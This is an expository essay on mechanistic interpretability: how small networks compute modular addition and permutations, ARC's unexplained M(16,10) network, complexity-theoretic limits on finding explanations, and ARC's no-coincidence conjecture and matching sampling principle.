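Similar networks can also solve the task in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on a circle of 59 numbers and varied how much the attention weights could depend on the inputs. An attention head can multiply because the weight it gives to one number may depend on another. Ordinary transformers learned the algorithm described above, which the researchers named the clock. When they forced the heads to always give the two inputs equal weight, the network learned what they called the pizza algorithm.

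This algorithm starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, or 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

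The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Doubling an angle requires only absolute values, which neurons can easily compute because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

With only one circle, the pizza algorithm fails on opposite numbers, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction to double. For example, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 have the same midpoint but different answers. This weakness helps to identify the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues reduced a network to one circle at a time and found that its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores of these reduced networks, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Overall accuracy was only 33% with a single circle and 91% with three together. The full network used more circles and made no mistakes.

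Many of the networks used neither algorithm in its standard form. By a strict criterion, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve instead, and the researchers left most of these for future study. The number of circles also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. An explanation of one modular-addition network therefore may not hold for another.

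### What the neurons were doing

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling step by running the neurons on every possible input. This check shows that the step happens, but it amounts to a table of outputs, so it compresses nothing. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for the method behind the step in networks with the same fixed attention.

They found that each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own angle φ, which determines the inputs it responds to. Its effect on the scores depends on almost exactly twice that angle. Adding up the contributions of all the neurons for one frequency gives a close approximation to an integral over the full circle:

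∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the distance factor. The network approximates an integral the way students learn to, by filling the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's angle sets the rectangle's position and height, and the neuron's weights set its width. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles cover the whole range.

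Yip and colleagues then measured the approximation's error. Over all inputs, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the error of between 48% and 70% from the weights, without running the network on every input. A limit below 100% shows that the interpretation has captured something real. But the limit is more than ten times the actual error, because the proof cannot fully account for how a surplus of rectangles in one place offsets a shortage next to it. Gross and colleagues encountered the same problem of unexplained cancellation in their max-of-4 networks.

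The neurons carried out the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula fitted the network's final scores better, explaining 98% of the variance, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. This is because most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. The weaker signal helps the correct answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed it but thought it played no significant part in the final predictions.

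The integration account also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds, and in 100 of them each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Within this group, the approximation error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies used. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses the separate question of why training settles on particular frequencies in two-layer networks.

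Modular addition is still one of the best-explained tasks that networks have learned. For the networks that fit the explanation, researchers can describe every main step from input to output, but they lack a short argument, based on the weights, that the remaining errors are small.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Permutations are a harder test because the order in which you combine them matters. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of rule for combining its members a group. The numbers on a clock also form a group under addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles, a and b, and identify the combined shuffle ab.

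Chughtai and colleagues proposed a generalisation of the clock algorithm. It represents each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), a square table of numbers, so that multiplying matrices combines the shuffles: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and uses its neurons to multiply them. It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the two shuffles then cancel. For numbers on a circle, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the clock algorithm. In their main example, traces from two such sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores.

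Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks of the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence that they multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Their explanation can be illustrated with cards. Suppose we want to know whether two shuffles move the first card to fifth place. The first shuffle moves it to some place, perhaps third, and the second shuffle moves the card in some place to fifth. The first card ends up fifth only if these two places are the same.

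A neuron can check whether the first card ends up fifth by adding two numbers, one for each shuffle. It assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for one shuffle, and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other. The sum is zero only when the places match, so a positive activation means that the first card does not end up fifth. Another neuron with the signs reversed is active when the sum is negative. Checking all 25 combinations of card and final place identifies the whole shuffle. Each neuron responds in the same way to all shuffles that send the card to the same place, and such a set of shuffles is called a coset.

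The evidence for this looked strong. More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed the coset pattern to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Reversing the signs for both shuffles left the accuracy at 100%, while reversing them for only one reduced it to zero. Stander and colleagues also replaced max(0, z) with |z|, which should let a single neuron detect every mismatch, and the loss fell. They concluded that they had completely reverse-engineered the networks, but warned that it is very hard to be confident about such conclusions, since two teams had studied the same kind of network and reached different conclusions.

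In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested the coset explanation by turning it into a compact proof of accuracy. For all 100 networks they trained on five-card shuffles, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of 0%, although the true accuracy was 100%. A poor bound can result from a weak proof rather than a wrong explanation. But when they repeated the earlier experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, the results still seemed to support it.

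Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In the main set of matrices, each card corresponds to one of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges the vectors as its shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron combines two of these vectors, and a complete circuit contains all 25 combinations. Neurons of this kind, and no others, have both of the properties that the earlier teams had observed.

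The new account also explains why networks learn some sets of matrices much more often than others of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit for the set learned most often needs only 25 neurons, while a circuit for a less common set needs 100.

If all 25 combinations are present and consistent, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. One input is then enough to check an idealised version of the network, and the rest of the proof limits how far the real network can differ from it. Checking a network this way took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing combinations. Wu and colleagues therefore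 claim to understand only about half of the networks. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) adds other ways of combining two shuffles, with the aim of computing before training what a network will learn.

### A network with 432 parameters

The networks in ARC's AlgZoo are much smaller, with at most 1,408 parameters, but they are harder to explain in some respects. An explanation must also account for their errors. The networks trained to find the second-largest number, such as M(2,2), take arbitrary real numbers as input, so nobody can try every input.

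M(4,3) takes three numbers as input, has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's analysis by approximate symmetries gives two estimates of this accuracy, using different amounts of compute, both roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less has a full understanding by surprise accounting too, but is less sure of this than for M(2,2). The analysis also let ARC's researchers build an improved version of the network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

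M(16,10) reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many linear pieces to check one by one, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. It found five, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that receive almost nothing from the other eleven. After rescaling, their weights are all close to 1, 0 or −1. If n₂ is the activation of neuron 2, and so on, and x is the next number in the sequence, each step approximately replaces the old activations as follows:

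- n₂ becomes max(0, n₂ + n₄)
- n₄ becomes max(0, x − n₂ − n₄)
- n₆ becomes max(0, n₂ − x)
- n₇ becomes max(0, n₂ + n₄ − x)
- n₁ becomes max(0, n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

With the short sequence 2, 7, 5, 3, the activations are:

| Number just read | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

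Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the current one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the current number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, which here goes 2, 7, 7, 7. Neuron 7 gives the difference between the running maximum and the current number. (Zero also counts as a candidate for the maximum, but this rarely matters in a sequence of ten.)

Neurons 6 and 1 compute what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima, again minus the current number. Neuron 6 leaves out the number immediately before the current one. At the end of the example, that number is 5 and the largest of the rest is still 7, so the activation is 7 − 3 = 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before the current one, which is 7. The largest remaining number is 5, so the activation is 5 − 3 = 2. Omitting a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The new maximum is then the second largest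 number, which the network has to find.

This looks like the beginning of a complete algorithm. ARC extended the idea by hand to a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, and this network is 99% accurate. But ARC gives three reasons why it has not explained M(16,10). First, most of the other eleven neurons have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small groups that can be read in this way. Second, nobody has matched most of the trained network's 16 neurons to the 22 in the handmade one, so the trained network may not use the same method throughout. Third, the analysis treats the weights as exactly 1, 0 or −1, but they only approximate these values, and the resulting errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

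The description of the five neurons can be correct without explaining the network's accuracy. If the network compared leave-one-out maxima as well as the handmade version does, it would be right about 99% of the time. It is right 95.3% of the time, and the description does not explain why the figure is not 99% or 90%. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences, however, takes a fraction of a second and measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The difficulty of explaining a network does not depend on size alone. The modular-addition network has several hundred times as many parameters, but one formula describes hundreds of its neurons because most of them follow the same simple pattern.

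### Attempts to meet ARC's challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the accuracy of M(16,10) from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would regard success as a major breakthrough.

Two readers posted partial analyses in reply on LessWrong, an online forum. One described four of the neurons as weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This description explained 99.2% of the variance in the four neurons' activity, but the reader had examined few of the other neurons and only partly understood how the network's weights produced the pattern.

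The other reader, Keane, found that almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, so the network seems to need all its neurons. But setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%. This suggests that the network's method works well for the two numbers that matter and its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Estimating the accuracy would require calculating how often that interference changes the answer.

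When asked for such an estimate, Keane looked at which neurons are active at each step. After a large input, the pattern of active and inactive neurons was quite stable. While the pattern stays fixed, the network is linear, so all the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. The matrix is different for each pair of positions that the largest and second-largest numbers can occupy. This makes the network much easier to analyse, but Keane was unsure whether it met the terms of the challenge, and it did not give an estimate of the accuracy.

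Nobody appears to have published a solution by early December 2026, with or without AI help. The closest results, such as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), apply to wide networks with random weights. But M(16,10) has only 16 neurons, and training has adjusted their weights to work together.

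## Do mathematical results rule out short explanations?

Nobody has explained M(16,10), but perhaps only because nobody has found the right approach. Some mathematical results seem to show that certain networks have no short and complete explanation, or have one that nobody could find in a reasonable time. "Explanation" means different things in these results, and most of them show less than they seem to.

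### Most functions have no short description

A function with a yes-or-no output for every combination of n yes-or-no inputs can be written as a table of 2ⁿ bits. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions, but fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions of at most k bits. With eight inputs, for example, the table has 256 bits, and fewer than one function in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the table.

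The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation significantly shorter than K(f) must give a wrong output for at least one input. This is true almost by definition, because a shorter program that was always right would itself be the shortest program. Rao concludes that nothing simpler than the model can explain it perfectly, but K(f) may be far smaller than the model. The modular-addition transformer has more than 200,000 parameters, or over six million bits at 32 bits each. A table of the correct answers to all 12,769 sums takes about 87,000 bits, and the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after division by 113" takes a few hundred. The rule describes only the answers, not how the network finds them, but it shows that the number of parameters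 is a poor guide to K(f).

Rao also considers smooth functions of several numbers. One can approximate such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and recording one value for each cube. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which Rao says is why models with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the calculation shows only that this many values are enough. Rao also states a lower bound for all such functions, but a constant function is a counterexample, because a single value describes it exactly regardless of the number of inputs.

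Trained networks are very unusual functions because they can be described far more briefly than by a table of their answers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 points takes about 1.2 million bits, so a table of an image classifier's answers would need 2^1,200,000 rows. A network with 100 million weights computes all those answers from about three billion bits. Lillicrap and Kording put the practical limit of compression for networks trained on ImageNet at 100,000 parameters, which is about three million bits, or roughly as much as the text of a novel. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) also cites pruning studies, which suggest that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance.

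A novel's worth of numbers is still neither brief nor readable, but this result reflects the methods researchers have tried, and a better method might produce something shorter or clearer. A short program for a function sets an upper limit on K(f), but no general method can prove that the program is the shortest. So although the counting argument shows that functions without short descriptions are common, it doesn't show that any particular network computes one.

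Theory gives some reason to expect training to favour functions with short descriptions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) considers the smallest weights that let a certain type of network produce a given string s. For complex strings, their total size is proportional to K(s)/log₂K(s), where K(s) is the Kolmogorov complexity of s. Engineers often penalise large weights during training, which should push networks towards simpler functions. But the theorem covers only the smallest weights that work, and gradient descent may not find them. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports another argument that neural networks are biased towards low complexity, but questions whether this is the kind of complexity that matters for a symbolic description.

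### A theorem about faithful explanations

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a result that looks more damaging. Four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough to interpret. Here, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

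The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Let x be a question and y the right answer, and let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives this answer. Someone who has the explanation can calculate these probabilities, and a standard coding method then needs only about log₂(1/Q(y|x)) more bits to specify y. This is a small number if the model performs well. The explanation and the extra bits together form a program that produces y from x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is C(y|x). Apart from small corrections,

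length of explanation + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x).

If the task is complex, C(y|x) is large, and a good model can then have only a long explanation.

This result is weak because C(y|x) can never be much larger than the answer itself, since a program can contain the answer and print it. The theorem therefore sets practically no minimum length for explaining a network that only outputs yes or no, such as a bracket classifier. For a chatbot that writes answers of 500 words, C(y|x) is at most about 20,000 bits, so the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with seven billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits even at eight bits per parameter, and that at their estimate of reading speed, a person would need 14 years to read it without a break. An explanation could be a million times shorter than the model and still satisfy the inequality.

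Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task in practice, and that they only hypothesize that real tasks are complex enough for the theorem to matter. They also leave *almost* completely faithful explanations for future work. They recommend that AI governance assume explanations will always be incomplete. That assumption may be prudent, but their theorem doesn't show that it's true.

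### Finding an explanation can be hard

A short explanation may exist and still be very hard to find. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if a fast algorithm can solve it, and in NP if a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

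Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer questions about different kinds of model. Suppose a model approves or refuses loans based on a form with yes-or-no answers:

| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k answers reverse this refusal? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
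| Are there k answers that guarantee this refusal, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Given a partly completed form, how many ways of completing it lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. The weighted sum works like a scoring table, approving a loan if the total reaches a threshold. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because there is no known fast way even to check a proposed solution. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as determining whether one exists.

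The first question is fast for a weighted sum because one can calculate how much each changed answer would add to the total and change the most helpful answers first. This doesn't work for a neural network, where the effect of one answer can depend on all the others. One can build a network that computes any given logical formula, so a fast method for all networks would also solve SAT quickly.

These results agree with the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. But they don't closely match how easily people can read a model. A scoring table fits on an index card, yet the third question is as hard to answer for a scoring table as for a neural network. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

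Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the inside of a network. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. Finding a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the same circuit must work for every input. Limiting the number of layers does not make either problem easy, and fast algorithms cannot in general get close to the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference between one input and all inputs partly explains why circuits that look right on test examples often fail on others.

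An easier version of the problem is to find a sufficient circuit for one input, along with one neuron whose removal would break it. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so removing neurons one by one must change the output at some point. The circuit just before that point is a solution, although it may contain many neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which removes parts of a network as long as its behaviour changes little, succeeds because it finds circuits of roughly this kind.

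All these theorems are about the worst case. They imply that no fast algorithm works for every network, including networks built to encode a difficult logic puzzle, which training may rarely produce. SAT is NP-complete, but SAT solvers work reasonably well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them to find circuits for single inputs. They doubt that trained networks are much easier than the worst case, because existing search methods often disagree with each other or return circuits that are not faithful. This is weak evidence, because a crude search method can also fail on an easy problem.

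Hardness also doesn't rule out a short explanation. Researchers found the clock algorithm by recognising familiar trigonometry in a network's weights, without searching through all its possible circuits. And explaining a network doesn't usually require the smallest possible circuit.

### What the refutation of ETH changes

P ≠ NP would rule out fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, but it wouldn't establish how slow the best algorithm must be. For a lower bound, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which every condition in the formula involves three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

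In October 2026, an AI model developed by OpenAI refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes it with a core algorithm that one of the company's models found without human input. Both results come with computer-checked proofs.

Running-time bounds that assume ETH, or a stronger version called SETH, have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One affected result, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026), relied on ETH to rule out certain efficient methods of checking properties of two-layer networks.

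The NP-completeness results of Barceló and colleagues and of Adolfi and colleagues do not depend on ETH. They still show that fast (polynomial-time) general algorithms are impossible if P ≠ NP, but whether P equals NP remains an open question. The new algorithm for 3-SAT does not run in polynomial time. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

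Adolfi and colleagues' results about networks with few layers need a further assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which is roughly that some problems remain hard even when one particular quantity, such as the number of layers, is small. ETH implies this assumption, so the refutation of ETH removes one argument for it but doesn't disprove it. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* treats it as a conjecture in its own right and gives evidence that it would be considerably harder to prove than P ≠ NP.

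In practice, the refutation doesn't make it easier to search for circuits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

### One network, many explanations

Even a successful search may not establish how a network works, because several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues examined this in networks small enough that they could try a very large number of possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

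They first ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to describe its neurons as logic gates whose values were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 such descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron can fit several descriptions, depending on which activations we treat as "on". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we treat everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5.

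Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps, and tested each match by changing the neurons' activations and comparing the effect with that of the same change in the algorithm. Across the two algorithms, 159 different matches passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

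When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

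One reply is that several descriptions of the same thing can all be true. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example themselves, and accept that a user who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Both descriptions of the neuron with activations 0, 1 and 2 are correct but incomplete, and both follow from the full description, which is that the neuron adds its inputs. They conflict only if someone claims that the neuron computes OR and nothing else.

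This reply works less well for the 85 circuits. The test shows that a circuit can compute XOR after the rest of the network has been removed, but not that the intact network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. They don't think choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because in their experiments it did not single out one candidate.

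None of this counts against short explanations themselves, since all the candidates were short. The difficulty is knowing which of them are faithful. In most of their experiments, Méloux and colleagues studied networks with at most a few dozen neurons.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells containing a single black one. Each new row depends on the row above. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The resulting pattern looks partly random, and the obvious way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row is to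 calculate all the rows before it.

Rule 90, which makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, is just as simple but has a shortcut. One can work out the colour of any cell in the millionth row from the binary digits of its row number and position, without calculating the earlier rows. A short rule can therefore produce a process with or without a shortcut, and it's hard to tell which from the rule alone. Wolfram's case for irreducibility rests largely on failed attempts to find shortcuts rather than on proofs.

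Irreducibility limits how quickly one can predict a process, but an irreducible process can still have a short description. A complete explanation of Rule 30 fits in one sentence, even if using it to predict the millionth row takes a long time. By contrast, most functions in the counting argument have no short description.

Nobody appears to have shown that any trained network is computationally irreducible. That would require proving that no quicker calculation gives the same outputs, and computer scientists can rarely prove this about any computation. Suzuki and Wang leave limits based on running time to future work. Some small networks do have shortcuts. Anyone can predict the modular-addition network's answers with ordinary arithmetic, and ARC calculated the error rate of M(2,2) without running it.

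The question is open for large language models, and the answer may depend on what the model is doing. If a model correctly works through Rule 30 row by row at a user's request, predicting its output may take as long as running the rule. But "it is applying Rule 30" would still be a short description of that output.

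## Is there reason to think that every network has an explanation?

The main argument that every network has an explanation comes from mathematics, where striking patterns almost always turn out to have a reason. ARC has developed this argument furthest. But it doesn't require explanations to be short or readable, so even if ARC is right, a network may still lack a full and brief explanation.

### Coincidences and reasons

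In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) attributes mathematicians' confidence that the digits of π are evenly spread to a *no-coincidence principle*, which says that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. If 7s became rarer in π, there would have to be a reason, and Gowers expects that almost any reason he can imagine would have a visible effect within the first million digits.

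One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

A number built from π, e and square roots should almost never come this close to a whole number by luck. This one does because, as number theory shows, it equals 640,320³ + 744 plus further terms that are all extremely small.

A reason in this sense can fall short of a proof. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If we assume that the primes are scattered at random, except that they avoid multiples of small numbers, we can estimate how many ways each large even number can be written as such a sum. Multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. Gowers reports that these estimates match computer tables remarkably well, which made mathematicians confident of the conjecture without a proof. ARC calls such arguments heuristic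 and hopes to explain networks in the same way.

The principle rests on experience. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes it as a basic belief that most mathematicians take for granted and cannot prove. Gowers applies it only to statements that are natural enough, and small coincidences need no explanation. For example, the thirteenth digit of both π and e is 9, but the chance of a match was one in ten. The philosopher Marc Lange argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that some mathematical facts are coincidental because no common explanation covers them.

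### A conjecture about circuits

A trained network makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees this as a coincidence that must have a reason somewhere in the weights. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns the general idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are simpler than neural networks. A reversible circuit turns a string of 0s and 1s into a string of the same length, and different inputs always give different outputs.

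A circuit that maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits is *special* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings as if at random, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, and for general n it is about e^(−2ⁿ). Some circuits are special for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones.

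The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, and for which two things are true:

- For every special circuit, some advice string makes V accept. Its length may grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Then only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in zeros, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of being special. V has to accept every special circuit of this kind, but the only advice available is that the first n bits don't matter, so V will also accept some circuits that are not special. If V were not allowed to make this mistake, the conjecture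 would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every logical formula that cannot be made true would then have a short proof that it cannot, which most experts doubt.

ARC chose this property because no one can check it by sampling. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could then try a few random inputs and would need no advice. When n is large, a circuit could have many inputs that violate the chosen property, and a random search would still almost never find one.

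To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checker fails, either by missing some special circuit or by accepting too many random ones. Finding one special circuit and proving it is special would not be enough, because the proof could serve as advice. But Neyman points out that a refutation could show that unexplained circuits exist without identifying any. He also reports that in ARC's experiments with small circuits, the special ones had very obvious structure. This supports the conjecture only weakly, since small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see.

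ARC doubts that anyone could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit is special purely by luck. If someone refuted the conjecture, ARC might give up its belief that networks are explainable and change its research direction. Its response would depend on why the conjecture failed, since the cause could be a technical flaw in how ARC stated it.

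### The same conjecture for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose replacing the circuits with neural networks with random weights. This works only if such networks behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Otherwise, an apparent coincidence may occur just because all the outputs are alike.

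They found that very wide and deep networks behave this way exactly when the activation function σ is non-linear and averages zero over a bell curve, meaning E[σ(z)] = 0 when z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The common function max(0, z) doesn't meet this condition because it is never negative and averages about 0.4. Suppose the sums entering a neuron for two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0. Their activations share the positive average, which raises the correlation to 0.32 in the next layer, then to 0.49 and 0.60, and eventually towards 1. A deep network of this kind therefore gives almost the same output for every input. Subtracting the average from the function makes the correlations shrink towards zero instead. The S-shaped function tanh also meets the condition, because its positive and negative values cancel.

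In Dunbar and Aaronson's version, a network has the rare property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. This property is too common as stated. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and roughly 37% of random networks should have none. No checker could accept all of these networks and still reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only half of the output numbers to be negative would make the property rare enough. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

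### The matching sampling principle

While the circuit conjecture concerns a property that either holds or doesn't, ARC's *matching sampling principle* concerns averages, such as how often a network makes an error. According to the principle, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network, does at least as well as sampling with the same compute, on average over a family of questions.

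ARC gives an example of what structure can add. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million. If the internal structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Observing even one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes roughly three million in total. But the estimate from separate measurements assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the explanation has to justify the assumption of independence.

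ARC defends the principle by arguing that sampling can detect only differences too large to be due to chance, and that such differences have a reason. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible reason is that several gates use the same input, which makes their results correlated. An explanation can include this correlation, and the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit.

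### Estimates for wide random networks

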